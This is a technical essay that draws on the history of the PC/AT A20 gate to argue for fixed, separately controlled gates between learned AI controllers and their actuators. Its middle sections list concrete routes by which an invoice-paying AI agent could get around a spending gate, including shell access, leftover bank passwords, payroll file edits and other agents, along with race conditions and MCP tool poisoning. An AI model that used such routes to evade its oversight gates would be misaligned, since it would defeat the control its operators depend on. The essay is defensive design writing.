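# The A20 gate and the case for a separate, non-learned switch between an AI model and its actuators

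## The A20 gate and the question it raises for AI systems

The A20 gate was a switch inside the IBM Personal Computer AT (PC/AT), a desktop computer released in August 1984. It sat on one of the wires that carry memory addresses from the processor to the memory. The switch could either pass the processor's signal through or block it, in which case the wire carried a zero whatever the processor did. IBM added it so that programs written for its earlier PCs, which had an older processor, would keep working on the PC/AT.

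AI systems raise a similar design problem. Trained models control more and more systems. A neural network might move a robot arm, or a language model might send email and pay bills. Nobody can list in advance everything such a model will do, much as IBM could not list every program its customers would run. One proposal is to put a simple switch with fixed rules between the model and whatever it acts on, outside the model and beyond its control. The A20 gate is an old, well-documented example of a switch in roughly that place, but it was never a safety device, so it offers only limited support for the proposal.

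### Twenty wires and a sum that needs twenty-one

The 8086, an Intel processor, and its close relative the 8088, which IBM used in the original PC of 1981, reach memory over twenty address lines, numbered A0 to A19. Each line carries one binary digit, so together they can pick out 2^20 = 1,048,576 different bytes, or 1 megabyte. But the registers in which the processor holds addresses are only 16 bits wide, and 16 bits count no higher than 65,535. Intel got around this by having the processor combine two 16-bit numbers, a segment and an offset:

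address = segment × 16 + offset

Programmers write the pair as segment:offset in hexadecimal (base 16, with the digits 0 to 9 and A to F), where multiplying by 16 puts a zero on the end. So F800:7FFF means F8000 + 7FFF = FFFFF, the last byte of the megabyte. Other pairs, such as F000:FFFF and FFFF:000F, refer to the same byte.

Adding one to the offset gives F800:8000, which is F8000 + 8000 = 100000 in hexadecimal, usually written 0x100000. In decimal, that is 63,488 × 16 + 32,768 = 1,048,576. In binary, it is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, and the 8086 has no wire for the twenty-first digit. The leading 1 is lost, the memory receives twenty zeros, and the processor reads byte 0. An address just past the top of memory therefore points back to the bottom, which is called address wraparound. The largest possible pair, FFFF:FFFF, gives 0x10FFEF, so a program can overshoot the top by at most 65,520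 bytes, and every overshoot lands in the lowest 64K of memory (1K is 1,024 bytes).

The PC/AT had a newer Intel processor, the 80286, with twenty-four address lines, enough for 16 megabytes of memory. The chip starts up in "real mode", which imitates the 8086 so that old programs can run. The imitation is inexact because the 80286 does the same sum but has a twenty-first line, A20, to carry the leading 1. F800:8000 therefore reaches 0x100000, the first byte above the old limit, instead of byte 0. IBM's *Technical Reference* (1984) for the PC/AT describes real mode as having 20-bit addresses and at most one megabyte of memory, which is accurate for the whole computer when its gate is blocking A20 but not for the chip alone.

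### Who needed the wrap

At least two important pieces of software ran past the top of memory on purpose.

The best evidence of which programs these were is a patent by Gordon Letwin of Microsoft, which Richard Wells pointed out through the OS/2 Museum, Michal Necasek's website on PC history. Letwin, whom the site's *MS OS/2 Patents* identifies as the later chief architect of the OS/2 operating system, filed it on April 10, 1985, about eight months after the PC/AT came out. In the patent, *Method and operating system for executing programs in a multi-mode microprocessor*, he explained that the 80286 does not copy the older chips exactly, and he named two kinds of programs that break as a result: those written in Microsoft Pascal and those that use the "Call 5" feature of MS-DOS.

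DOS inherited Call 5 from CP/M, an operating system for 8-bit computers. A CP/M program requested a service from the system by calling address 5. The two bytes stored at address 6 gave the destination of the jump and, because CP/M sat directly above the program's own memory, also indicated how much memory the program had. Tim Paterson, who wrote the system that became MS-DOS, wanted CP/M programs to still work after a mechanical translation to the 8086, so he had to reproduce both uses. The number at address 6 had to be a plausible memory size, such as FEF0, a little under 64K, but the call had to reach the DOS entry point near the very bottom of memory, at 0xC0. Paterson therefore picked a segment so high that adding the offset gave an address past the 8086's 1 MB limit. In DOS 2.0, as the discussion under OS/2 Museum's *Another witness against WordStar* shows, the target was F01D:FEF0,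 which works out to F01D0 + FEF0 = 0x1000C0. An 8086 wraps that address to 0xC0, but an 80286 does not, so the call lands in the wrong place.

Microsoft's Pascal compiler, among the first software packages for the IBM PC in 1981, was the harder case. The programs it produced kept their data in a single segment of up to 64K, with constants and fixed variables at the top. At startup, each program copied the fixed data there, beginning at offset 65,534 and working down. If the memory available for data ended at 32K, a 64K segment with its top at 32K would have to begin at minus 32K. The 8086 has no negative addresses, but wraparound has the same effect. Segment F800 begins 32K below the one-megabyte mark, so its upper half, from F800:8000 onward, wraps to the first 32K of memory.

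The programmers knew that the data segment value could be negative. The OS/2 Museum found the comment "may be negative" next to it in the start-up source code, which Microsoft and IBM supplied. Slightly more complicated code could have avoided part of this. But IBM sold early PCs with less than 64K of memory, and on those the bottom of the segment had to be below zero unless Microsoft reworked how the program located its own data.

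Letwin worked for Microsoft and was listing what breaks on an 80286, so IBM's reason for adding the gate has to be inferred from his list. The inference seems safe, since Microsoft supplied both DOS and the Pascal compiler to IBM and Letwin was writing while the problem was still recent.

For years, people usually blamed a different program, the word processor WordStar. The *MS-DOS Encyclopedia* of 1986 named it as a program that called address 5 and that Microsoft had to keep working, and Andrew Schulman repeated the story in *Undocumented DOS* in 1990. The OS/2 Museum believed it too, until old copies of WordStar surfaced. It tested version 3.24, from about February 1983, by setting a breakpoint on the Call 5 entry, which would halt the program if it got there. WordStar read the memory size at offset 6 but never reached the breakpoint. Version 3.20, from 1982, did not use the call either.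 Nobody has examined version 3.02, but it would not run on PC DOS 1.1 or later, so a designer working on a 1984 computer had no reason to care about it.

Some programs did use Call 5. In *Somebody Put a SPELL On Me* (2018), Jeff Parsons found an email he had written in December 1987, when the only example he had come across was the SPELL utility in Microsoft Word. The OS/2 Museum found copyright dates of 1981, 1982 and 1984 in that family of spelling tools, so some of the code may well be older than the PC/AT. Still, a handful of spelling tools is a weak reason to change a computer's hardware, and most of the case for the change rests on Pascal. EXEPACK, the Microsoft file-packing tool behind much of the later trouble, is no better a candidate than the spelling tools, since the earliest copies found for the OS/2 Museum's *WordStar needs address wraparound?* date from 1985.

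### The fixes IBM passed over

IBM could have left line A20 alone and fixed the software instead, and OS/2 Museum's *The A20-Gate Fallout* describes how. For Call 5, a new DOS could have put a one-byte interrupt instruction at address 5. An interrupt transfers control to the operating system without a destination address, so no address needs to wrap. For Pascal, DOS could have loaded programs above the first 64K, where the bottom of the data segment never drops below zero. The smallest PC/AT came with 256K, so there was room, though the lowest 64K would have become much less useful.

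Doing this only for the programs that needed it would have been harder, because DOS would have had to recognize them. By 1984, IBM and Microsoft alone had released several versions of the Pascal start-up code. They had also published the source so that customers could modify it, and nobody knew how many had.

Letwin's patent describes a two-part software fix. DOS keeps Pascal programs out of the lowest 64K and places an instruction just above the one-megabyte mark that jumps to the real entry point. A Call 5 that fails to wrap then still reaches the entry point, and line A20 can stay on permanently. The OS/2 Museum notes that Call 5 works well without wraparound once a copy of the entry code sits above one megabyte.

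All of these repairs need a new version of DOS, which is probably why they were not adopted. In 1984 people commonly started their computers from a floppy disk that carried its own copy of the operating system, and some software companies sold their programs on such disks. A customer who started a new PC/AT from a 1982 disk would be running the 1982 DOS, without any repairs Microsoft had made in the 1984 version. A change to the wire works whichever disk starts the computer, including disks IBM did not know about.

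So IBM added a gate to the address line for bit 20. When the gate is blocking, bit 20 of every address is zero, so 0x100000 becomes 0 and wraparound is restored. Forcing one signal to zero was enough because the PC/AT had no cache (a small fast memory close to the processor that holds copies of recent data). The gate also needed a control signal, and the keyboard controller, a small chip that mainly handled communication with the keyboard, had spare output pins. IBM's list of that chip's eight output bits gives bit 0 as the system reset, bit 1 as "Gate A20" and bits 2 and 3 as undefined; the rest are for the keyboard. The built-in start-up program set the gate to blocking before it handed over to the operating system, and IBM expected ordinary DOS programs to run that way.

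The OS/2 Museum calls the arrangement "clearly an afterthought". It argues that, in hindsight, IBM should have left A20 alone and forced software to adapt, but acknowledges that the tradeoff looked different in 1984, before other programs had any use for memory above one megabyte.

### The same question about a learned controller

IBM put its constraint on the wire because it could not find and correct all the programs. Anyone who puts a trained model in charge of something has a similar but worse problem. The Pascal start-up code at least had a comment saying that the segment might be negative, while a neural network is a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, with no comments to explain them. This raises the question of whether a fixed, separately controlled gate should stand between a learned controller and its actuators.

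In a robot arm that picks parts out of a bin, a neural network might take in camera images and output a speed for each joint many times a second. The network is the *learned controller*, because its choice of action comes from training. The motor drives that turn those speeds into movement are the *actuators*. An engineer can install a *non-learned gate* between the controller and the actuators. This is a component with fixed logic that a person can inspect, and it allows, refuses or replaces each command before it takes effect. Here it might be a circuit that compares every commanded speed with a limit and cuts off all commands when someone steps through a light beam in front of the bin. As with the A20 gate, this report calls the gate's two positions "passing" and "blocking". "Open" and "closed" could cause mistakes, because a closed switch lets current through but a closed door keeps people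 out.

For this arm, standing still with the brakes on is normally a *safe state*, a condition in which the equipment does no harm if left there. If the arm is holding something heavy above a workbench, stopping dead may not be safe, and the gate can hand over to a *fallback controller*, a much simpler program that engineers have verified, which lowers the load and parks the arm. The gate itself also needs checking, because a sensor stuck at "clear" gives the same reading as a working sensor whose beam nobody has crossed. A technician therefore has to run a *proof test* every so often, deliberately breaking the beam and checking that the arm stops.

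The software example is an assistant, built on a language model, that reads a small firm's email, answers it and pays the invoices. Its actuators are the mail server and the bank's payment interface. The gate could be a forty-line program on another computer that holds the bank password, which the assistant never receives, and forwards a payment only if the payee is on a list and the day's total stays under $2,000. The spending cap is a *safety property*, meaning a rule that, if broken, is broken at an identifiable step, in this case a particular payment. A forty-line program cannot detect whether a reply to a customer is misleading. To check that, the firm would need a *learned judge*, a second trained model that scores the reply and may get it wrong.

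A gate like this can work correctly and still be useless. If the assistant can write to the bookkeeper and ask for a transfer by hand, money can leave without passing through the gate. The gate then lacks *complete mediation*, the condition that every path from the controller to the actuator goes through it. A gate must also be *separately controlled*, which requires that the gated system cannot change the gate's position or rules. If the list of approved payees is in a folder that the assistant can edit, the gate fails this condition, even though it is still non-learned.

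### Where the comparison is weak

The A20 gate fails that last requirement. The processor whose addresses it masked also set it, by sending a command to the keyboard controller, and Letwin described such hardware as working "under software command". Any DOS program could send the same command. The history of the A20 gate is therefore evidence of what goes wrong with a gate that lacks the separation, not evidence that a separately controlled gate works. Much of what it shows about wiring, timing and checking also applies to gates that are separately controlled.

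The A20 gate also had a different purpose. IBM wanted old programs to get the memory they expected, so a blocking gate silently redirected an access above one megabyte to another address instead of refusing it. For a Pascal program, that was the correct address. A payments gate that worked this way would send the money from a forbidden transfer to another account, which would be worse than having no gate.

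IBM also did not design the gate to withstand an opponent, and DOS offered no protection against hostile programs. In 1989 John Switzer warned that Call 5 was a "back door" into DOS. He was correct that it bypassed the usual monitoring point, but the OS/2 Museum replies that any program running on DOS already had control of the whole computer, so one more small hole made no difference. Programs of the 1980s that interfered with the A20 gate did so by accident or to get at more memory. Their record is poor evidence about a learned controller that has found in training that getting past a gate brings reward, or about an assistant following instructions that a scammer has hidden in an email.

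Letwin's patent contains something closer to a protective gate in a part unrelated to wraparound. He proposed extra hardware to contain old programs while they ran in real mode. One circuit would check each input or output operation against a list of valid addresses, and another would check each memory operation against a list of authorized ones, held in its own memory. The gate in the PC/AT had no list and acted on one bit of the address in the same way whichever program was running.

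## Where the gate sits and which paths avoid it

A gate affects only what passes through it. In the PC/AT, every address the processor sent to memory used the wire IBM had gated. Later computers kept the switch but added parts around it, so some memory accesses no longer reached the wire. A language-model agent has many more ways to act than a processor has routes to memory, so where its gate sits matters at least as much as the rules inside it.

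### What the mask does to an address

A blocking A20 gate sets bit 20 of an address, which is worth 0x100000, to zero and leaves the other bits alone:

address at the memory = address from the processor AND NOT 0x100000

Forcing bit 20 to zero lowers an address by one megabyte if the bit was one and leaves it unchanged otherwise. So 0x100000 becomes 0, 0x200000 stays the same because only bit 21 is set, and 0x300000, which has both bits set, becomes 0x200000. Counting megabytes from zero, the gate hides every odd-numbered one and redirects its addresses to the one below. A PC/AT with the full 16 megabytes would lose the use of eight.

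IBM's gate does more than imitating the 8086 requires. A real-mode program cannot form an address above 0x10FFEF, so only the first 64K past one megabyte needs to wrap. IBM presumably chose this design because forcing one wire to zero takes less circuitry than comparing each address with a limit.

Other makers reproduced the effect on old programs without copying the circuit. According to OS/2 Museum, Compaq's 386 computers made the second megabyte repeat the first and left the rest of memory alone. It also reports that some other manufacturers had their own variations.

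| Address from the processor | Bits 21 and 20 | PC/AT, blocking | Compaq 386, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x0FFFFF | 0, 0 | 0x0FFFFF | 0x0FFFFF |
| 0x100000 | 0, 1 | 0x000000 | 0x000000 |
| 0x200000 | 1, 0 | 0x200000 | 0x200000 |
| 0x300000 | 1, 1 | 0x200000 | 0x300000 |

Two gates can behave the same in every case their designers considered and still block different things. An old DOS program never used the addresses in the last two rows, so it ran equally well on either machine. A program that used four megabytes would lose two of them on one design and one on the other when the gate was blocking.

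### A cache in front of the gate

The external gate stopped being sufficient when Intel put a cache inside the processor. The i486 had an 8 KB on-chip cache, according to its data sheet (Intel, 1992). A cache labels each copy of data with the memory address it came from. When a program reads one of those addresses, the processor supplies the copy and sends nothing out to memory.

Suppose Intel had changed nothing else. A program reads 0x100000 while the gate is passing, and the cache stores that byte under that address. Then the gate switches to blocking, and an old program reads 0x100000, which should return byte 0. The gate works and is set correctly, but the read never reaches it because the cache returns the stored byte from above one megabyte.

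The opposite error is just as easy to produce. While the gate is blocking, a read of 0x100000 fetches byte 0, and the cache stores it under 0x100000, where it remains after the gate switches to passing. Emptying the cache at every switch would fix both errors, but a third occurs even if the gate never switches. The cache can hold byte 0 twice, under address 0 and under 0x100000, and when a program writes to one copy, the other goes out of date.

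Intel's solution was a new input pin, A20M#, which carries the gate's position into the chip. (The # means that a low voltage switches the function on.) O'Reilly's *A20 Mask* explains that the 486 masks bit 20 before it looks in the cache or starts a memory transaction. The switch stayed outside the processor, but the masking moved inside, ahead of the cache, so it applies to a program's accesses whether or not the cache can serve them.

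The mask still doesn't apply to some addresses. Devices such as disk controllers can take over the memory bus and write data without the processor's help. IBM's original circuit acted on the output of the processor's own A20 pin, so it presumably never constrained these devices. A processor with a cache has to monitor the addresses they write to (called snooping) so that it can discard outdated copies. According to IBM's data sheet for the 6x86, the processor applies the A20 mask to the external bus and the internal cache but not to snooping. The exemption makes sense because the other device did write to the address it put on the bus.

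Cyrix, a competitor of Intel, sold the 486DLC as an upgrade that fitted the socket of an older 386 processor. The chip had 1 KB of internal cache and an A20M# pin, but standard 386 boards had nothing to connect to that pin, so the chip could not detect the gate's position. OS/2 Museum's *386 Cache Coherency* explains that the processor did not cache the first 64K of any megabyte by default. Every access to those regions therefore went out over the bus, where the external gate could act on it.

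That restored correct behavior, but it left the bottom of memory without a cache, and DOS used that part more than almost any other. Once the system was running software that would leave the gate in one position, such as a protected-mode operating system, a utility could turn normal caching back on. Anyone adding a gate to an existing AI system may face the same choice. If a shortcut avoids the gate and nobody can extend the gate to cover it, the remaining option is to close the shortcut and accept the loss of speed.

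### Modes in which the processor ignores the pin

Intel later exempted some kinds of software from the gate. Intel's developer's manual (2023) describes two cases, system management mode and virtualization. In system management mode, the processor suspends the operating system and runs the manufacturer's built-in firmware, for instance to manage power. The processor blocks the A20M signal when it enters this mode. Virtualization lets one computer run several operating systems as separate virtual machines. The instruction that turns on virtualization fails if the mask is active, and the processor blocks the signal afterwards, so the mask and virtualization can never be active together. Returning from system management mode to virtualization also removes the mask.

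*GETSEC[ENTERACCS]*, the reference entry for an instruction that starts specially authenticated code, describes a third exemption. The chip internally forces the signal off while that code runs.

These exemptions keep the mask from sending the processor to the wrong code. Firmware for system management mode starts at a low address whose bit 20 is zero, but the manufacturer can move it. If the new address has bit 20 set and the gate is blocking that bit, a processor without the exemption fetches instructions from one megabyte lower, where ordinary software may have put its own. Attackers used a similar redirection against Microsoft's Xbox console, changing where it fetched its first instructions after a reset. OS/2 Museum writes that the gate became "a security liability" over time.

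*x86 architecture*, an online reference on these processors, says that a processor should ignore the A20 signal in system management mode but that some do not. It also says that a processor should ideally obey the signal outside real mode, whereas O'Reilly says that the surrounding circuitry should activate it only in real mode. Given this disagreement, a programmer could not tell from the gate's name what it covered.

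All three exemptions protect trusted software from a switch that less trusted software can set. AI systems will need exemptions too, if only so that a technician can move a robot arm while its gate is blocking. They do no harm as long as the learned controller cannot put the system into the exempt mode. Anyone who claims that every action goes through a gate should therefore list the modes in which this is true.

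### Complete mediation and the routes around an agent's gate

James Anderson took up this problem in computer security in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which set out the idea of a reference monitor, a component that enforces a system's access rules. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates its three requirements: it must mediate every relevant access, resist tampering, and be small and well specified enough for people to analyze. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included the first requirement, which they called complete mediation, in their principles for designing secure systems. The principle also rules out relying on an old approval, because the facts behind it may have changed.

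On an i486 without the A20M# pin, some reads would have bypassed the gate, and some cached data would have reflected an earlier gate setting.

For the assistant that pays a small firm's invoices, the intended route to the firm's money is a call to the payment tool, which goes through the gate. The firm may well have given it others:

- With a shell, the assistant can type commands as a person would. It could write a short program that logs in to the bank with a password left in an old configuration file. A gate that checks which tool the assistant calls would record only that it ran a command.
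- An open network connection leads to every other service that can move money, including an online shop that has the firm's card on file.
- In a shared folder, the assistant might edit the spreadsheet of salaries that the payroll program uploads each Friday. The payment would happen days later, and the bank would receive it from the payroll program.
- Another agent, such as one that orders supplies, may accept requests from the assistant and have a spending limit of its own.

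A gate in front of a tool also controls only the call, and the tool may do more than its description suggests. Many agents find and call their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer such tools. The study found conventional security flaws in 7.2% of them and "tool poisoning", in which a tool's description contains malicious instructions for the model, in 5.5%. A gate can still stop what a misled model then tries to do. It gives less protection against a conventional flaw in the server, because the server lies beyond the gate and an attacker who exploits the flaw may need no further approval. The figures come from public code and may not match the tools that businesses install.

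Listing routes is useful, but it is a weak way to achieve complete mediation because the list is never certain to be finished. A stronger way is to find the last point that all the routes share. Wu and colleagues similarly define an execution boundary as the last point at which something can still refuse an action before it affects the outside world. For payments from the firm's account, that point is the bank's interface. If the gate has the only working password, the shell, the network connection and the payroll spreadsheet can move money out of that account only through the gate. The firm would also have to remove the payroll program's own password, and changes like this make complete mediation hard to add later.

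The bank password does not prevent other kinds of harm. The firm would need a gate where data leaves its network to stop the assistant from leaking customer records, and another gate in the file system to stop it from deleting files. A sound gate design also does not ensure that every route passes through the gate. Wu and colleagues treat this property, called complete mediation, as one that depends on each installation and that their specification cannot guarantee.

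### Stopping a robot at the drive

The neural network that picks parts out of a bin normally sends joint speeds to the robot's controller, a computer that plans the motion and passes it on to the motor drives. But the controller is seldom the only way to reach the motors. A technician can plug a laptop into a drive's service port, and other devices on the cable between the controller and the drives may be able to write a speed directly. If the computer running the neural network is also connected to that cable, a gate inside the controller cannot block commands sent over that connection.

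A stop command sent through the robot's software has the same weakness. It travels by the same route as the motion command it should cancel, so it fails if the planning program has crashed or if a newer speed command overrides it. When the software works, though, this is the gentlest way to stop, because the arm slows down along its planned path and the motors keep holding its weight.

The alternative is to remove the drive's ability to turn the motor. An industrial drive typically turns the motor by switching six power transistors on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern that makes the motor's magnetic field rotate. A function called *safe torque off* disables the signals that switch the transistors on, usually through two separate inputs so that one faulty wire does not defeat it. The drive may still receive and process speed commands, but the motor produces no torque. This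 holds whether the commands come from the neural network, the controller or a laptop, because they all act through the transistors.

The power transistors play the same role for the robot as the bank's interface does for the invoices. Intel had to move its mask in the opposite direction, to a point before the cache, because the accesses split after that point. In each case the gate belongs where all the paths meet, and an engineer can find that point only by tracing the paths.

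After safe torque off, a moving arm coasts, and a raised one falls unless a brake holds it. A gripper that works on compressed air has a separate valve, so it may open or stay shut whatever happens to the motors. The drive also stays connected to the mains, so it is not safe to repair. Engineers often combine a software stop with safe torque off. The software gets a fixed time, perhaps half a second, to bring the arm to rest, and then a separate timer removes the torque whether or not the arm has stopped.

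### The gap between the check and the action

A gate that covers every path can still act on outdated information. The A20 gate did not have this problem on the wire itself, because it altered the address in transit and the memory received exactly what left the gate. Most gates for AI agents instead check a proposed action and, if they approve it, another program carries it out a little later, when the information they checked may be out of date. Security researchers call this weakness *time of check to time of use*.

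The assistant can exceed the $2,000 daily limit if it submits two payments close together. Suppose it has spent $1,500 today and submits two $400 invoices at almost the same moment. The gate adds the first to the day's total, gets $1,900, and approves it. Before that payment goes through and the gate updates its total, it checks the second invoice, gets $1,900 again, and approves that too. The firm has spent $2,300, although the rule was correct and the gate applied it to every payment.

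Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps between the tool calls of a single agent. They started with 97 tasks from an existing test collection that covers banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They kept the 66 tasks that needed at least two calls and did not involve planted instructions, and examined the correct sequence of calls for each by hand. In 56 of these, an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it staying the same.

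The study tested three remedies with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences but only 14% in the plans the agent made. The third remedy fused two calls into one tool, so the model did not have to read the first result before making the second call. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three remedies in place, the share of executed task runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks if the percentages refer to all 66.

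The fused tool is the most useful result, and it should carry over to newer models because the model no longer acts between the two calls. It still leaves a gap of 0.07 seconds. Another program can change a file in far less time, and nothing in the timing test prevented the data from changing between the calls. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only one other paper on the subject, which found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change after the agent has decided what to click.

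A shorter gap may be good enough in practice, but it cannot support a guarantee. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, gives a proof. Let s be the state of the world when the gate checks action a, and let e be some outside event that changes the state to s*. If the check and the execution are separate steps, this sequence is possible:

check a in s → approve → e happens → execute a in s*

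The rule allowed a in s but forbids it in s*. In the invoice example, a is the second payment, e is the completion of the first, and the total goes from $1,500 in s to $1,900 in s*. Checking again just before execution does not solve the problem, because e can happen after the second check. Better data does not solve it either, because the gate still has to read the data before it acts.

Fernandez's solution is to make the decision and the change of state one *atomic* step, which nothing else can interrupt. The invoice gate could lock its running total, compare it with the limit, add the $400 and only then unlock it. The gate would then check the second payment against a total of $1,900 and refuse it. Likewise, if the assistant proposes a payment at ten o'clock and the gate refers it to a manager who approves it at three, the gate has to check the payment against the total at three.

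The proof assumes that outside events can happen between the two steps and that the gate cannot prevent them, and its conclusion follows almost directly. Fernandez accepts that a system that does one thing at a time has no such gap, and that ordinary database locks can provide atomicity. The classification of existing products is more useful in practice. Fernandez classifies several widely used authorization systems, including Open Policy Agent and AWS IAM, as non-atomic because they return a decision and leave another program to act on it. The only product rated fully atomic is the Agent Control Protocol, which comes from Fernandez's own series of papers, so that rating is not independent evidence.

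Wu and colleagues, at a security company in Chengdu, turn a similar idea into a specification. The agent must first fill in every detail of the action, such as the exact amount and recipient. If the rules allow the action, the system can issue a single-use grant for that action alone. When the agent presents the grant, the system rechecks the current conditions, marks the grant as used and carries out the action, all as one step. Changing the recipient after approval makes it a different action, which needs a new decision.

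A small version of the gate was tested on simulated money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one process tried to cancel a grant while another tried to use it, and every trial ended in a valid state. These are good results for the part that software can control, but both the grants and the transfers were inside the test system. A real bank is on the other side of a network, and if the connection fails just after the gate marks a grant as used, the gate has no record of whether the money moved. The specification includes no claim that a used grant proves a completed payment.

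A gate cannot lock the state of the physical world, so a person can still step toward the robot arm between the check and the movement. Engineers allow for this by placing the light beam far enough from the arm. If the arm needs half a second to stop after someone breaks the beam, a person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 0.8 meters before it stops. The beam therefore has to be at least 0.8 meters from the nearest point the arm can reach, plus a margin for an outstretched hand.

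## Who can set the gate

Even a gate on every path gives little protection if the system it constrains can switch it. Any program on the PC/AT could switch the A20 gate by sending a command to the keyboard controller, and computer makers later added other ways for software to switch it.

### The commands that switch A20

The keyboard controller was an Intel 8042, which Computers Are Bad's *the keyboard controller* (2022) describes as a general-purpose microcontroller, a small computer itself. Nobody extracted and analyzed its program until 2009 or 2010. The gate therefore had its own hardware and obscure software, but these did not make it independent of the processor.

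A program reaches the 8042 through ports, which are numbered addresses for devices instead of memory. It first writes the command D1h to port 64h (the h marks a hexadecimal number), which makes the controller put the next byte it receives on its output pins. The program then writes that byte to port 60h, usually DFh (1101 1111 in binary) to set the gate to passing. Bit 1, the second digit from the right, controls the gate, so DDh (1101 1101) sets it to blocking. This method is slow because the program must wait before each write for the controller to take the previous byte.

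The same byte drives other pins, and bit 0 is the processor's reset line. IBM warned programmers never to write a zero there because it would reset the processor. According to OS/2 Museum's *IBM PC/AT 8042 Keyboard Controller Commands*, the processor then stays in reset, so it cannot send the command that would release it, and someone has to turn the computer off. Careful programs therefore read the current byte with command D0h, change only bit 1 and write the result back, as the sample code in OSDev Wiki's *A20 Line* does. This hazard is the closest thing in the PC/AT to a block that the processor could not lift by itself.

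IBM's PS/2 computers offered a faster way to control the gate, through port 92h, and most other makers copied it. A program needs three instructions to read the port, set bit 1 and write the value back. But on some machines the port has other functions, and writing to it can blank the screen.

Unlike the A20 gate, bit 3 of port 92h is a lock that software can apply but not remove. Setting the bit to one makes the stored power-on password inaccessible, and software can write to the bit only while it is zero. IBM could presumably have built the A20 control the same way, but then the computer could not have switched back and forth between old and new software, which was the control's purpose.

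The built-in start-up software, or BIOS, eventually offered a standard way to set the gate. A program calls interrupt 15h with a function number: 2400h to set the gate to block, 2401h to set it to pass, 2402h to read its position, and 2403h to find out which hardware controls the machine supports. According to *Int 15/AX=2403h*, an entry in a reference list of PC interrupts, IBM classifies function 2403h as optional. The calls can fail, such as when the keyboard controller is in a "secure mode", but they take no information about which program is calling or why.

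| Control | For passing | For blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard controller | D1h to port 64h, then DFh to port 60h | D1h to port 64h, then DDh to port 60h |
| Port 92h | write with bit 1 as one | write with bit 1 as zero |
| BIOS interrupt 15h | function 2401h | function 2400h |
| Port EEh, on some chipsets | read the port | write any value |
| AT&T 6300 Plus | write 90h to port 3F20h | write 0 to port 3F20h |

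The last two rows are examples of schemes that individual makers devised. On the chipsets with port EEh, reading the port changed the gate, even if a program was only checking what was there.

These differences became a problem around 1987, when Microsoft's memory driver HIMEM.SYS and other new software needed to reach memory above one megabyte. OS/2 Museum counts a dozen routines for switching A20 in some versions of HIMEM.SYS. Microsoft's *Specifying A20 Handlers with HIMEM.SYS /M in MS-DOS* lists routines numbered up to 17 for DOS 5.0 and 6, including ones for Toshiba, Philips and Dell machines. The driver tried to identify the computer and choose the right routine. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting HIMEM.SYS* says that this could never be foolproof, and that users of a misidentified machine had to find the right setting by trial and error.

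HIMEM.SYS also let other programs supply the routine that controls A20. *Int 2F/AX=4330h*, from the same list of interrupts, describes a call the driver makes so that an outside program can offer to handle A20 on a machine HIMEM.SYS does not support. If a program answers, its code sets the gate from then on. This is sensible for a compatibility driver, but in a protective gate it would let any program loaded early enough to answer the call take over the switch.

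A computer with several of these controls usually combines them with a logical OR:

passing = keyboard controller OR port 92h OR any other control

A program can let the A20 signal through with any one control, but may have to change all of them to block it. With three controls, only one of the eight combinations of settings blocks the signal. Each control a manufacturer added gave software another way to let the signal through.

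A protective gate should combine its controls with AND, so that it opens only when every control allows it. With three controls, seven of the eight combinations block. This makes the gate more of a nuisance, because one faulty control can stop work, but no single control can open it.

### How EMM386 took over the switch

The Intel 80386 made it possible to keep ordinary programs from controlling the switch. The chip runs code at privilege levels from 0, which has full access, to 3, which has the least. *Structure of a V86 Task*, a section of the chip's manual, explains that an old program can run at level 3 in "virtual 8086 mode" while a supervising program, the monitor, runs at level 0. EMM386, a memory manager that Microsoft supplied with DOS, was one such monitor.

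EMM386 relied on two features of the processor. The first is a list of ports for the monitor to watch. According to Intel's *8086 Emulation*, when a program tries to use a listed port, the processor raises an exception, suspending the program and running the monitor's code instead. The second is paging, which uses a table to translate the program's addresses into physical memory addresses, one 4K page at a time.

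Suppose an old program tries to make the gate block by writing D1h to port 64h. The processor suspends the program and starts EMM386, which records that the next byte for port 60h will set the output pins. The program resumes and writes DDh to port 60h, and the processor suspends it again. Because bit 1 of DDh is zero, EMM386 edits the page table to map the 64K above one megabyte to the same physical memory as the lowest 64K, without changing the real gate. This gives the program the wraparound it needs. If the program later writes DFh, EMM386 restores the original table entries.

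The edit is small because 64K is only sixteen pages. *A20 Line Services (64KB Wraparound)* describes the same method in IBM's OS/2 2.0. The first megabyte takes 256 table entries, and sixteen more entries repeat the first sixteen. The repeated entries create some extra work, because when OS/2 moves a shared page to disk, it has to mark both entries as absent. Otherwise a program could still use the old location through the unmarked entry.

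Meanwhile, the real gate stays set to passing. EMM386 needs this because, on a computer with two megabytes of memory, a blocking gate would hide the whole second megabyte, including any part of EMM386 stored there.

Under EMM386, an old program can still set the A20 gate to either position. But its command is now only a request, handled by software the program cannot overwrite. EMM386 grants every request because there is no reason to refuse. A protective gate could use the same arrangement to refuse some requests.

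### A way out of the monitor

Other software soon needed the privileges EMM386 had reserved for itself. Programs called DOS extenders let large applications run in the 80386's protected mode, where they could use all the memory, but a program at level 3 cannot switch to that mode on its own. Phar Lap and Quarterdeck's *Virtual Control Program Interface specification v1* (1989), usually called VCPI, set out how a monitor should help with the switch. The companies wanted customers to be able to run both kinds of software without turning one off.

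Under VCPI, a DOS extender asks the monitor to switch it to protected mode, and the monitor loads the extender's own system tables, including its page tables. *Virtual Control Program Interface*, a chapter in a technical book on OS/2 2.0, identifies the weakness in this arrangement, which is that the extender then runs at level 0. The list of watched ports does not constrain code at that level, so the extender could write to port 92h and change the real gate. VCPI requires the monitor to leave A20 enabled at all times, but the hardware does not enforce this on the extender.

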